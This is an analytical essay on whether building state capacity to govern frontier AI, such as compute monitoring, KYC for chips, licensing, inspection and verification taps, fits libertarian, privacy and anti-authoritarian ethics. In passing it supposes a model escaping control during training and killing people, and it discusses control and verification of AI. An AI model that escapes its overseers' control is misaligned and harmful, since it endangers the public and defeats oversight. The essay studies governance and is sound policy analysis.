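# State capacity to govern AI, judged by libertarian, privacy and anti-authoritarian ethics

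## What is state capacity to govern AI, and what would make it good on most ethical views?

State capacity is a state's ability to find out what is happening, decide what to do about it, and carry out its decisions. Passing a tax law, for example, does not give a government the capacity to tax unless it can also find the taxpayers, assess their incomes, and collect what they owe. State capacity to govern AI depends on whether officials know who is training the most capable AI models, understand what those models can do, and could stop a project if the law required it.

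Many proposals for AI safety need this capacity. A rule that developers must test dangerous models before release achieves little if the government cannot tell who is building them. Supporters often add that the capacity is worth having whatever one's ethics, since almost nobody wants a catastrophe. Three groups have reasons to doubt this. Libertarians hold that people have strong rights over their persons and property, which a state may not override merely because the result would be better. Defenders of privacy object when authorities gather information about people who have done nothing wrong. Anti-authoritarians ask who will hold the power next, and whether anyone will be able to remove them.

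### Infrastructural and despotic power

The sociologist Michael Mann (1984), in *The autonomous power of the state*, distinguished two things people mean when they call a state powerful. Despotic power is the range of actions that a state's elite can take "without routine, institutionalised negotiation with civil society groups". Infrastructural power is the ability to reach into society and carry out decisions across the whole territory. Mann's example of a despot is a Red Queen who can have anyone beheaded on a whim, but only if the person is nearby. Most historical despots had trouble reaching people who were out of sight. Modern democracies have little despotic power and a lot of infrastructural power. Their leaders cannot kill or expropriate opponents at will, but their tax offices assess income at source, which Mann says no state could do before about 1850.

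The two kinds of power can vary separately, and Mann derived four types of state from them.

| | Low infrastructural power | High infrastructural power |
|---|---|---|
| **Low despotic power** | Feudal: medieval European states, which governed through magnates, clerics and towns | Bureaucratic: today's capitalist democracies |
| **High despotic power** | Imperial: ancient Egypt, Persia, Rome | Authoritarian: Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union, roughly |

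Proposals to build state capacity for AI aim to increase infrastructural power. On Mann's scheme, a democracy could gain much more of this power without changing category. But Mann argued that, in practice, more infrastructural power brings more binding rules, which make despotic power over individuals, and perhaps over marginal groups, more likely. He also thought that capitalist democracies are strong against individuals and weak against dominant groups. The intended targets of AI governance include some of the richest companies in the world, so the new capacity might weigh most heavily on people it was never meant for. *Mann, war, and cyberspace* (2018), an article on the United States, raises the possibility that infrastructural power could be used for despotic ends, especially in wartime, though it also describes that power as reciprocal, with benefits for firms and civil society.

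### The four instruments

"Compute" is the computing power, mostly from specialised chips in data centres, that developers use to train and run AI models. Compute monitoring means rules or devices that tell an authority who holds or uses large amounts of it, and sometimes for what. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), by researchers from OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI and several universities, describes versions that differ greatly in how much they reveal. In the least intrusive, officials use public figures about a company's chips to estimate what it could build. Governments could also require developers and cloud providers to report large training runs, or keep an international register of AI chips. The most ambitious version would monitor what the chips are used to compute, with methods designed to keep the underlying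 data private.

Know-your-customer (KYC) rules come from banking, where a bank must establish who a client is before opening an account. For compute, sellers and cloud providers would have to verify their customers and report some of them. Such rules are needed because most users of AI chips rent them, so a register of owners would miss them. Heim, Anderljung and Belfield (2024), in *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute*, would apply KYC only to direct purchasers of large amounts of capacity. They would also rely on information that providers already hold, such as chip-hours, chip type and how the chips are networked.

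Licensing forbids an activity until an authority permits it, whereas a reporting duty lets a developer go ahead once it has filed the report. The main proposals concern frontier models, meaning models at or near the highest level of capability at a given time, and could require permission before training or before release. Governments already license the export of some chips. In November 2026 the United States announced that it would require permission for shipments of advanced chips to four South-east Asian countries, according to The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand* (2026). Under de facto licensing, companies wait for official approval although no law requires it.

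Technical expertise inside government means employing people who can read a developer's safety tests, run their own, and tell serious results from trivial ones. It looks like the least coercive instrument, and the other three depend on it. If a company reports how many operations it used to train a model, the report is useless to an office where nobody knows what a model of that size might do. A licensing authority without experts has to either refuse applications blindly or take the applicant's word. Relying on the applicant's word is one route to regulatory capture, in which regulation is steered toward the interests of the regulated firms.

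### Why chips are the usual point of control

Developers build AI models from data, algorithms and compute, and need skilled people to combine them. Sastry and colleagues argue that compute is the easiest of these to govern, citing four properties.

A large AI supercomputer is detectable because of its size and power use. It contains tens of thousands of chips, draws up to dozens of megawatts (as much as tens of thousands of American households), and sits in a building that can cover several football fields. But an operator could hide the machines underground or inside some other industrial plant, and an aerial photograph of a data centre does not show which models are running there.

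Compute is also excludable. Whoever holds a chip can cut off a user, and nobody else can use its computing power while one customer is using it. Data and algorithms are harder to restrict, because once someone has downloaded them, further copies cost almost nothing. Sastry and colleagues recall that the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s. Restrictions on chips can be evaded too. Chinese firms that could not buy Nvidia's most advanced chips rented time on them in data centres elsewhere in Asia, and The Business Times reports that Washington has announced a clampdown on this remote access.

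Anyone with access to chips can count them and measure their speed, memory and connections. Markets have started to treat compute as a measured commodity. In late 2026, S&P Global Energy announced daily price assessments for rented capacity on four Nvidia models, quoted in dollars per chip-hour. Skilled people can't be measured this way, and Sastry and colleagues say that civil liberties such as privacy and freedom of association rightly limit any attempt to govern them. For someone who cares about liberty, the best argument for governing compute may be that an authority that can count chips has less need to monitor researchers.

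The last property is a concentrated supply chain. One manufacturer, Taiwan's TSMC, makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, and Nvidia dominates their design. Observer's *Even Nvidia's Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang's Rubin Chips* (2026) puts Nvidia's data-centre revenue at $107.6 billion for the quarter ending 25 October 2026. It also reports that Google and Microsoft have designed their own chips and that Google now sells systems built on its chips, so a government would have to watch more than one chip designer.

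These properties hold only for large amounts of compute, and some dangers come from smaller amounts. Better algorithms and hardware keep lowering the compute that a given capability needs. Some specialised models also take little compute to train. Heim and colleagues point out that AlphaFold 2, which predicts protein structures at a superhuman level, took fewer than 10²³ operations, under a thousandth of the threshold in the example below. Once a developer publishes a model's trained parameters (making it an open-weight model), anyone with enough hardware can run it. Heim and colleagues reply that as long as extra compute keeps improving models, the most capable models of the day will still come from a few very large users of compute. That seems right, but it limits the claim to those models.

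### A worked example: who falls under a threshold

Rules of this kind usually apply above a set total number of operations used to train a model. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶, more than any developer had then used. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the number remains a common reference point. The European Union's AI Act imposes extra duties for models above 10²⁵.

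Suppose a training run takes exactly 10²⁶ operations, on chips that each perform about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. Nvidia's H100, an older data-centre chip still in wide use, reaches roughly that speed in a well-run training job.

- 10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds, or about 69 million chip-hours.
- A hundred days contain 8.64 × 10⁶ seconds, so finishing in that time takes about 29,000 chips.
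- At 10.2 kilowatts for a system of eight chips, the figure Sastry and colleagues use, the chips draw about 37 megawatts before networking, storage and cooling.

The cost of the run depends on the rental price used. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that completed rentals averaged $2.74 an hour in mid-October 2026, which would make the run cost about $190 million. The median advertised rate was $3.53, which would make it $245 million, but a customer for 29,000 chips is unlikely to pay the list price. One-year contracts are closer to how such a customer would buy. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) reports that their rates rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, which would raise the cost of the run from $118 million to $163 million. Prices probably kept climbing after that, since Observer reports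 that customers renewing multiyear rentals of this generation of chips agreed to pay up to twice their original rate. A fair guess for late 2026 is about $200 million, plus staff, data and failed experiments.

A person with one such chip would need almost 8,000 years to reach the threshold, and a university with a thousand would need about eight. A rule at 10²⁶ therefore covers almost only companies and governments with very large budgets. At a threshold of 10²⁵, a run of the same length takes 2,900 chips and about $19 million, which a well-funded start-up could afford. In March 2024, Heim and colleagues counted only three or four models above that threshold.

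A fixed threshold also reaches smaller buyers as computation gets cheaper. Sastry and colleagues estimated that the computation a dollar buys doubles every two to two and a half years. If that continued, the $190 million run would cost under $50 million after five years. Renting computation became more expensive in 2026, so the trend is uneven, but anyone who accepts a threshold because it affects only very large companies has a reason to ask who will revise it.

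### What a robust good is

A robust good is a measure that is worth having under most plausible ethical views. Clean water is an easy case, because even a libertarian who objects to the taxes that pay for it wants the water. State capacity is a harder case because, like the taxes, it is a means, and its worth depends on what its holder does with it.

Someone who calls the capacity good on almost any ethical view might be making any of three claims:

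- **It is good on every view.** By the standards of each view, the world goes better with the measure than without it.
- **It is acceptable on every view.** Nobody's principles forbid the measure, though some people may see no benefit in it.
- **It is good only with certain safeguards.** The bare measure may be bad on some views, and what deserves support is a package, such as a KYC rule together with a law that stops officials from using the records for anything else.

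Evidence for one of these is easily mistaken for evidence for another. Heim and colleagues argue that a KYC rule confined to large buyers would place almost no privacy burden on consumers. If they are right, a defender of privacy can accept the rule, but she still has no reason to want it. That reason would have to come from the danger the rule is meant to avert, and she may doubt that the danger is real.

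The claim about safeguards has its own difficulty because one package has to satisfy everyone at once. A safeguard that improves the measure on one view can make it worse on another. A defender of privacy may want the authority to delete customer records after a few months, while someone who fears regulatory capture may want it to keep and publish them so that outsiders can check whether it treated favored companies leniently. The safeguards also have to last, and a legislature can usually repeal them later.

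Under the definition, a robust good need only be good on most plausible views, so a single dissenting view would not disprove the claim. But the constitutions of most democracies reflect concern for liberty, privacy and limits on rulers. If people who start from those concerns have good grounds to reject the capacity, calling it a robust good is at best premature.

### The safety case in short

The argument for building this capacity starts from the possibility that frontier AI could cause harms too large for anyone to compensate for afterwards. Heim and colleagues argue that a government is justified in acting before harms of this size occur instead of punishing them later. To do that, it must be able to detect what might cause them. Very large stocks of chips are among the least personal things it could monitor. The run in the example involves one buyer, 29,000 chips and enough electricity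 for a town. A state without this capacity will still act in an emergency, and officials who cannot tell which data centre matters may close all of them or seize whatever they can find. On this argument, a narrow capacity that a legislature sets up in calm conditions and limits by law threatens liberty less than broad powers that officials improvise in a panic.

Much of the argument's force for liberty-minded readers comes from the step about emergencies, since it appeals to what they already care about. That step is also a prediction about how governments behave, and it could be wrong, because officials in a panic might expand the narrow capacity into the broad powers. Heim and colleagues, who support governing compute, call it a "double-edged sword" that a government could also use to infringe civil liberties or entrench an authoritarian regime.

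## When do liberty-focused views allow the state to use force against a risk?

Suppose a company is about to start a training run on 29,000 chips. A government agency asks to see its safety tests and its plan for keeping the model under control, and the company refuses. The best available estimate is that the run has a one in a thousand chance of killing ten million people, so the expected number of deaths is 10,000. With about eight billion people alive, each person's chance of dying is one in 800,000, roughly the risk of a long car journey.

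Anyone who decides by expected harm would send the inspectors in, since an inspection does far less harm than 10,000 deaths. People who put liberty first think this reasoning leaves something out, but they disagree about what.

### Nozick on risky acts

The philosopher Robert Nozick gave one of the most detailed libertarian accounts of risk in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He treats rights as side constraints, which are moral limits on what anyone may do to a person, even for a better overall result. Suppose a mob is killing and burning its way through a town, and an official could calm it by punishing a man he knows to be innocent. Nozick forbids the punishment even though it would reduce the total number of rights violations. A person can accept pain at the dentist for their own later benefit, but a society is not a person who can make that trade, because the innocent man would suffer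 for the benefit of others.

In a footnote, Nozick asks whether someone may break a side constraint to prevent "catastrophic moral horror", but says he hopes largely to avoid the question. So neither side can settle the argument about AI by citing him on catastrophes.

Side constraints don't automatically protect the company, because they allow self-defence, even against someone who threatens others innocently. But it is unclear whether a small chance of harm counts as a threat. One possible rule is that an act violates a person's rights once the expected harm to them reaches a fixed level. Nozick points out that, in the natural-rights tradition, stealing a penny already violates someone's rights, so the level would have to be very low. If a life counts as $10 million, near the figure that American regulators use, then a one in a billion chance of death is worth a penny. The training run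 imposes more than a thousand times that risk, but keeping a gas boiler in a block of flats probably exceeds it too. Nozick concludes that it is hard to imagine a principled way for the tradition to draw the line.

A company that caused ten million deaths could not compensate for them afterwards. At $10 million a life, it would owe $100 trillion, which no company could pay, and the people killed could not receive it. Nozick also argues that some acts frighten people even when they know they will be fully compensated, and that this fear is a reason to prohibit the acts. He therefore allows people to forbid some risky acts before any harm occurs, provided they compensate anyone the ban puts at a disadvantage compared with others. His example is a driver with epilepsy. Almost everyone drives, and this driver might never hurt anyone, so those who take him off the road for their own safety owe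 him something, such as the cost of taxis. A manufacturer barred from using a dangerous process can earn a living in other ways, so his neighbours owe him nothing for stopping him. A frontier developer with other products to sell looks much more like the manufacturer.

Reason's early review of Nozick's *Anarchy, State and Utopia* describes a case even closer to that of a data centre. A man keeps a machine on his own land that probably won't blow up but might destroy the whole neighbourhood. The reviewer reads Nozick as allowing the neighbours to stop him if they compensate him for any disadvantage, but leaves readers to decide whether Nozick is justified.

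Nozick also suggests that people may prohibit an act only if it is wrong in itself or would be dangerous even if no one later decided to do wrong, a restriction that matters a great deal for AI. If a country were spinning a roulette wheel that had a 0.025 chance of inflicting the damage of war on its neighbour, the neighbour could attack in self-defence. If the country were only building up its army, and experts gave the same chance that it would later attack, the neighbour could not attack, because the country would still have to choose to do wrong. Under this principle, people could not even prohibit someone from publishing the plans of a bank's alarm system.

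The company's one-in-a-thousand risk could be of either kind. If the model might escape control during training and kill people, the company is like someone spinning a roulette wheel. If a terrorist might later use the finished model to design a weapon, the company is more like the publisher of the alarm plans. Restraint may also be legitimate where a dangerous AI seems to make the further decision itself. Nozick allows that we may restrain people we regard as mere mechanisms already set in motion, and it would be odd to treat software more leniently.

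Supporters of early intervention will reply that the later decision may come when nobody can stop it. Nozick considers a similar objection, about a rival group that is growing too strong to resist. He answers that it is "not absurd" to make the people it threatens wait, if the early steps are harmless in themselves and commit nobody to a later wrong. That is hard to accept when waiting could lead to ten million deaths, and most readers may stop agreeing with him here.

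Nozick's rules cover even a mild duty to report. He counts a requirement to visit an official once a week as "preventive restraint", along with curfews and gun control, and he condemns any such scheme that lacks adequate compensation. For a large company, adequate compensation might be only the cost of complying. His account of trials also suggests an argument for openness. He holds that a person facing punishment may resist until he has enough information to see that the procedure is reliable and fair. By analogy, people exposed to a dangerous training run could demand evidence that it is safe. The company could then demand the same of the inspectors.

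A measure passes Nozick's test if it stops an act that seriously endangers others even if no one makes a further wrongful decision, and if those who impose the measure compensate the people it disadvantages. Some libertarians would deny the state even this power. Warren (2026) argues in *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick's Attempt to Justify the State* that Nozick's defence of a minimal state fails at every step. But even if no state is legitimate, individuals have a right to defend themselves, and someone would still have to decide when a small risk counts as a threat.

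### What officials know and what they want

Classical liberals focus less on when a risk becomes a threat than on who would judge it. Friedrich Hayek argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that the knowledge an economy depends on is scattered among millions of people and that no central office could collect it. In *The Constitution of Liberty* (1960), he argued that coercion harms freedom least when it follows general rules that people know in advance and that also bind the rulers. He thought a state could still restrict the sale of poisons or firearms to qualified people, as long as everyone who qualified had a right to permission and could enforce it in an independent court.

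An agency that may inspect any company it finds worrying fails Hayek's test, but a law that requires inspection of every training run above 10²⁶ operations could pass. His argument about knowledge is less of an obstacle to inspection than to ordinary economic planning. The company probably does know more about its model than the agency does, but the people who might die don't trade with the company, so it can't learn from prices how much avoiding the risk is worth to them.

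James Buchanan, a founder of public choice economics, thought people should study politics "without romance". Officials respond to incentives, as shopkeepers do. An inspector who misses a catastrophe will lose his career, while one who delays a harmless model for a year may suffer nothing, so he has a reason to be too strict. If he hopes to work later for a company he inspects, he also has a reason to be too lenient, which can lead to the regulatory capture that George Stigler thought common. Someone persuaded by Buchanan would require a rule to work tolerably well when ordinary, ambitious people run it.

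Some people in this tradition nevertheless want a stronger state. The economist Tyler Cowen named their position "state capacity libertarianism" in Marginal Revolution's *What libertarianism has become and will become* (2020). He argues that markets need a strong state to maintain and extend them, and that a strong state need not be large or tyrannical. Denmark's government is larger than he would like, but he considers the country one of the freer places in the world. He blames many of America's failures on excess regulation and many others on a government that can't get things done. He also warns that rapid increases in capacity can be very dangerous, citing the earlier history of Germany and Japan. On this view, a government would do better to build a competent AI office over several years than to create a powerful inspectorate after a scare.

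Critics doubted both the argument for state capacity libertarianism and its prospects. Econlib's *State Capacity versus Libertarianism* says that Cowen makes eleven assertions and hardly defends them. Mises Institute's *Thoughts on Tyler Cowen's "State Capacity Libertarianism"* objects, much as Buchanan did, that skilful technocratic government has no political constituency. Law & Liberty's *The Inadequacy of State Capacity Libertarianism* accepts that government must be adequate to its challenges but defends the ideal of a small state. A writer for the Acton Institute agrees with the economist Bryan Caplan that "state capacity" is largely a tautological academic fad. That criticism is strong if people call a state capable because things went well and then explain the success by its capacity, but much weaker if they measure capacity separately, for example by checking whether an office can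 find out who is using 29,000 chips. The Buchanan-style objection is harder to answer, because Cowen's list describes a state that is both strong and limited without explaining what would keep it limited.

### Privacy as a right and as a protection for thought

Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis defended a right "to be let alone" in *The Right to Privacy* (1890). They argued that exposing a person's private life wrongs him even if no further harm follows. A second argument is that people give up some activities when they are watched. In 1958 the US Supreme Court refused to let Alabama force the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, to hand over its membership lists. Members whose names had become public had lost jobs and received threats, and the Court reasoned that exposure would deter others from joining. The legal scholar Neil Richards extended this argument to reading and thinking in *Intellectual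 Privacy* (2015), since people who think they are being watched tend to avoid unpopular ideas.

Both arguments apply much more strongly to people than to companies. A corporation has trade secrets but no private life to expose, and reading its electricity meter doesn't stop anyone from holding an unpopular opinion. The arguments become stronger if inspectors can search employees' messages or customers' conversations with earlier models. A defender of privacy can accept a measure if the authorities need the information, collect no more about identifiable people than they need, and have a reason to look at those particular people.

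The last condition can conflict with Hayek's preference for general rules. Police usually need grounds for suspecting a particular person before they search a home, and a law that exposed everyone equally would not satisfy a defender of privacy. The conflict hardly arises with a few very large data centres, since a rule can cover them all and still reveal little about anyone's life.

### Freedom from other people's unchecked power

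Philip Pettit argues in *Republicanism* (1997) that a slave who goes years without interference from a kind master is still unfree, because the master could interfere whenever he liked. Pettit calls this domination, and thinks an employer or a husband can dominate people just as a government can. A law can interfere with people without dominating them if it has to follow their interests and they can effectively contest it.

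This makes republicans the least sympathetic to the company. It has decided, on its own authority, to expose eight billion people to a risk, and none of them can find out how large the risk is or object to it. A sufficiently capable model could also give the company the kind of power over others that Pettit had in mind. Carelessness about accidents doesn't seem to be domination in itself, since the company can't use an accident to get its way, but the company still decides alone whether everyone else faces the danger. A republican would apply the same standard to the agency, because inspectors who can enter whenever they like without giving reasons would hold arbitrary power too.

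In *The Liberalism of Fear* (1989), Judith Shklar treated cruelty as the worst political evil and assumed that some officials will be brutal unless somebody prevents them. She accepted that any legal system causes a little fear, but objected to the fear caused by arbitrary, unexpected or unnecessary force. By this standard, a scheduled visit to a data centre is a minor matter, but a secret power to detain engineers would be intolerable even if it were rarely used.

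Caplan is more worried about a tyranny that lasts. In Econlib (2005), he wrote that the best thing one can say about the main totalitarian regimes is that they did not last very long. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and life in China became more normal after Mao's death. In *The totalitarian threat*, Caplan (2008) considers whether a future totalitarian regime could last longer. Quoting the chapter on Econlib (2008), he gave a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge in the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand years, though he admitted that the figure involves guesswork. He also argued that turning to world government to prevent other catastrophes could make this one more likely.

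An anti-authoritarian therefore judges a power by what the worst plausible successor to the present government could do with it, and rejects the power if it would help that successor stay in office. This holds even if the present government is decent and promises to give the power up later, since governments often keep part of what they acquire in emergencies.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

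*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) gives the strongest reason to doubt that a society can safely keep to these tests. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed or moderately harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and nobody could uninvent it. Nuclear weapons need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make, but Bostrom imagines a world where anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, a piece of metal and some glass. A few people would do it whatever the penalty, and he thinks even a government that kept control would end up using informers, constant digital monitoring and raids on homes.

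He states the hypothesis as a conditional. If technological development continues, it will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". Three features define this condition:

- States can't watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for a small group to commit a serious crime.
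- No reliable mechanism solves global coordination problems when vital national interests are at stake.
- People and states have diverse motives, and some actors would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves.

Devastation here means an outcome at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall in world output of more than half lasting over a decade. A training run with a one in a thousand chance of killing 15% of the world's population would expose each person to about a one in 6,700 risk of death.

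Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He concludes that there is a "pro tanto reason" to strengthen surveillance and preventive policing, meaning a reason that others may outweigh. He thinks even people who distrust surveillance would presumably accept much more of it if it were necessary to prevent the occasional destruction of whole regions. This is plausible as a claim about what most people would accept, but it doesn't show that the surveillance would be necessary, or that a government would stop there.

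According to a summary in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson (2018) replied that he doubted technology is making the world steadily more vulnerable, and he warned against relying too much on governance. Caplan's argument is also a reply, since he fears a world government with excellent policing. The Next Web (2019) lists restricting technology and changing the range of human motives among Bostrom's other ways to make a vulnerable world safe. A liberal would find these at least as alarming if a state imposed them.

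For frontier AI, Bostrom's argument supports less surveillance than his imagined world suggests, because a government can find the few organisations that carry out the largest training runs without watching everyone. Inspecting those runs is similar to the targeted measures he discusses for biology, such as background checks in some laboratories and close monitoring of a small number of companies that make DNA to order. If the same capability later needs only a few chips, the situation will be closer to his imagined world, and a narrow inspection power will no longer be enough.

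Suppose that creating a permanent inspectorate raised the chance of a thousand years of totalitarian rule from Caplan's estimate of 5% to 5.1%. The state would be accepting an extra one in a thousand chance of such rule to remove the training run's one in a thousand chance of causing ten million deaths. Most people would refuse that exchange. But if companies did a hundred such runs with independent risks, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 9.5%, and the inspectorate would look much better. The result depends on how much an inspectorate adds to the danger of tyranny, which nobody has measured.

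### One refusal, five verdicts

| View | May the state force the inspection? | What the answer depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Rights-based libertarian | Yes, if the run itself could kill people, with compensation for any disadvantage. No, if the danger lies in later misuse by others. | Whether someone must still decide to do wrong |
| Classical liberal and public choice | Yes, under a general rule with appeal to a court. No, at the agency's discretion. | Whether the rule existed beforehand and can survive ordinary officials |
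| Privacy | Yes, for the tests and control plan. No, for a general search of messages and users' conversations. | What the inspectors learn about people |
| Republican | Yes, and the state probably should, if the company can challenge the inspectors. | Whether imposing a risk that others can't contest counts as domination |
| Anti-authoritarian | Yes, for a limited inspection by an agency that others can abolish. No, if it requires a power that a tyrant could use to stay in office. | How much the power adds to the danger of lasting tyranny |

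All five allow some version of the inspection, in large part because the case supplies an estimate of the risk, one in a thousand. But the agency wants to see the tests partly because it has no reliable estimate. Requiring it to prove the danger first would rarely let it inspect, while letting it act on suspicion would make the company's rights depend on the judgement of officials who have their own reasons to exaggerate.

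A general rule avoids this problem because the agency inspects every training run above a certain size and needs no estimate for any one company. Hayek's followers could accept this, but a strict follower of Nozick would object that most of the companies inspected may threaten nobody. He could accept the rule only if very large training runs are dangerous as a class, like a hazardous manufacturing process, and the state compensates those it disadvantages.

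If the company instead plans to publish the model's parameters, and the whole risk comes from strangers who might misuse them, the follower of Nozick would let the company refuse inspection. A republican would still demand it, since the public is no better able to contest the risk than before. The two would disagree even if they accepted the same probability and number of deaths, so better forecasts would not resolve the dispute. An anti-authoritarian might side with either, depending on how many people the state would have to watch after publication to prevent the misuse.

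## Does monitoring computing power amount to surveillance of people?

Whether monitoring computing power amounts to surveillance of people depends on what the government collects. An inspector who examines one company's training run learns mostly about that company. A government that monitors computing power continuously might learn only where some data centers are, or it might learn what millions of people ask their AI models.

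### Five levels of monitoring

Suppose the 29,000 chips from the earlier example are in a data centre whose owner rents them out. One customer is a small legal charity that uses an AI model to prepare asylum cases.

| What the authority learns | What that means here | Who begins to object |
|---|---|---|
| Where the chips are | An address and a count | Followers of Nozick |
| Who owns them | The name of the data-centre company | Nobody new, if the owners are large companies |
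| How much each customer uses | The charity rented eight chips for six hours on Tuesday | Defenders of privacy |
| What kind of work runs | The charity was running a finished model, not training one | Classical liberals and anti-authoritarians |
| What the prompts and answers contain | The clients' names and histories | Republicans, and everyone above |

Followers of Nozick object even to a duty to report computing power, unless it meets his conditions on danger and compensation. Their objection isn't about privacy. An anti-authoritarian might add that a future tyrant could use a list of owners to decide what to seize, but a tyrant could find large data centres from their electricity use anyway.

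Usage reports can reveal what a small organization is doing, though they are harmless for a large company. If a small charity's use triples in the week after a minister announces mass deportations, an official can guess what its staff are working on without reading anything they wrote. A high threshold removes most of this problem, because a rule that starts at 10²⁶ operations covers no charities.

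Classical liberals begin to object when officials ask what kind of work is running, because someone must then judge whether a workload looks dangerous, whereas anyone can check a number of chip-hours. Hayek's followers want a published rule to decide beforehand which workloads count as dangerous.

Anti-authoritarians worry that equipment installed to monitor chips could later be used to read people's prompts. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the amount, allocation and location of compute among the things that inspectors can verify now or soon. To find out what the chips are doing, *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes taps on a data centre's network cables, which would show whether the chips are training a model or answering users (inference). Isolated computers would analyse random samples of the captured evidence. That evidence can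 identify every pass of data through a model, so a tap that reveals the kind of work may be close to one that reveals the content. People would notice if a government that had relied on usage reports began installing taps. Once the taps were in place, however, the government might be able to read prompts just by changing what it does with traffic it already captures.

Civic republicans could object to any of these measures if the people affected had no way to challenge it. Their case is strongest against access to content, because the power to read the charity's files at will is domination in Pettit's sense. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, from the research institute MIRI, which favours strict controls on AI, acknowledges that robust enforcement "carries potential for mass surveillance" but expresses doubt that verification and privacy have to conflict.

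### The risks that supporters list

Supporters of compute governance have raised many of these worries themselves. Sastry and colleagues warn of threats to personal privacy, leaks of commercial and strategic secrets, economic harm from badly designed rules, and concentration of power.

A leaked report of computing use can reveal a company's plans even if no one has read a prompt. A rival that learned a company had used 29,000 chips for a hundred days could estimate how large the company's next model will be and what it cost. An office that collects such reports from every developer holds a summary of the industry's plans, which makes it a good target for spies.

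The paper also lists ways the controls could fail, including better algorithms and evasion, and these worsen the risks to liberty. If developers can reach a dangerous capability with a tenth of the compute, a government that wants to keep catching them has to lower the threshold. Each reduction extends monitoring to smaller organisations, whose usage reveals more about particular people.

The guardrails Sastry and colleagues propose are to leave small-scale computing alone, develop methods that protect privacy, use compute controls only for risks that justify action before harm occurs, periodically review which technologies need control, and add substantive and procedural safeguards. Leaving small users alone would protect most people's privacy. It would do much less about concentrated power, because that power lies in the large data centres that would still be controlled. Sastry and colleagues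 also disagree among themselves about which of the mechanisms they describe, if any, would be desirable.

### Lu's constitutional argument and the Clipper chip

American constitutional law may already distinguish between levels of compute monitoring. In *Compute Monitoring* (Harvard Journal of Law & Technology, 2025), Lu argues that a government may require reports of objective quantities, such as the processing power a customer used or how long a training run lasted. She thinks it runs into constitutional trouble when it demands subjective assessments or access to customers' data.

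Her example is a rule the Department of Commerce drafted in January 2024. It would have required American cloud providers to report foreign customers who trained large models with capabilities that could help with malicious cyber activity. A provider can measure the length of a training run, but it may have to examine the model or its training data to find out what the model can do. The draft didn't explain how anyone would determine a model's capabilities.

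Cloud providers have designed their services to prevent that kind of examination. As Lu describes, Amazon and Microsoft let customers keep their own encryption keys. Both also offer confidential computing, which processes data in an isolated part of the hardware that even the provider can't read.

The Fourth Amendment prohibits unreasonable searches by the government. Lu argues that a provider may count as the government's agent if it has no independent purpose for monitoring its customers. The government could also rely on the third-party doctrine, under which people generally lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they hand to a business, such as the telephone numbers they dial. Lu accepts that this may leave usage figures unprotected, but not encrypted content, because customers who take steps to secure their data can reasonably expect it to stay private. If the government claims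 that customers consented by accepting the terms of service, the strength of that claim depends largely on how clear and specific the terms were.

This argument holds for the charity if it encrypts its files. It is weaker for someone who types a question into an ordinary chatbot, because the provider normally has to process the question in readable form to answer it.

Lu argues that an order to write a decryption tool is probably compelled speech under the First Amendment, because code is expressive. This seems weaker than her argument about searches. Since 1994, American law has required telephone carriers to build networks that police can tap, although it doesn't make them decrypt messages they have no key for. Apple made a free-speech argument like Lu's in 2016, when the FBI wanted it to write software to help unlock a dead gunman's iPhone. The FBI got into the phone another way, and no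 appeals court settled the question.

Lu's subtitle describes compute monitoring as a revival of the debate over encryption backdoors, which are deliberate ways to bypass encryption. The best-known episode in that debate began in 1993, when the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls. Two government agencies would each hold half of every chip's key, and police with legal authority could obtain both halves. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that a user could disable police access and still encrypt calls. Few people bought the device, and the government abandoned the scheme within a few years.

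The Clipper scheme split the key between two agencies, which protected callers only as long as both followed the rules. Police still had to choose a particular line to tap, whereas permanent taps in a data centre would capture everyone's traffic and let officials decide later whose to read. The comparison doesn't apply to a government that only counts chips, since it doesn't need anybody's key.

### Plan A

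In July 2026, AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* added a detailed proposal to this debate. Its "Plan A" is a year-by-year scenario that a group of forecasters led by Daniel Kokotajlo recommends rather than predicts. In it, the United States and China agree to slow AI down so that superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) arrives in 2040 instead of 2030.

Neither government trusts the other, so each must be able to check that the other is keeping the deal. The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text, explains how in *Introducing Plan A*. The two governments take joint control of the supply of new chips and trace existing ones through customer records and the size of data centres, which by the scenario's estimate would find 98.5% of them. The chips then go to licensed data centres, where each side's auditors can inspect the other's work. *Verification for International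 AI Governance* (2025) also considers such checks possible within a few years, given serious effort.

The plan leaves the last 1.5% of chips hidden instead of searching every laboratory for them. By its estimate, a secret project with so few chips would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. This spares many people a search, but the plan can work only for a limited time. Alexander accepts that an agreement like this becomes impossible to verify once academic-grade hardware can train a dangerous AI, and that preventing such progress altogether could take "authoritarian-seeming interventions". He wants the two countries to get what they need from the deal before then.

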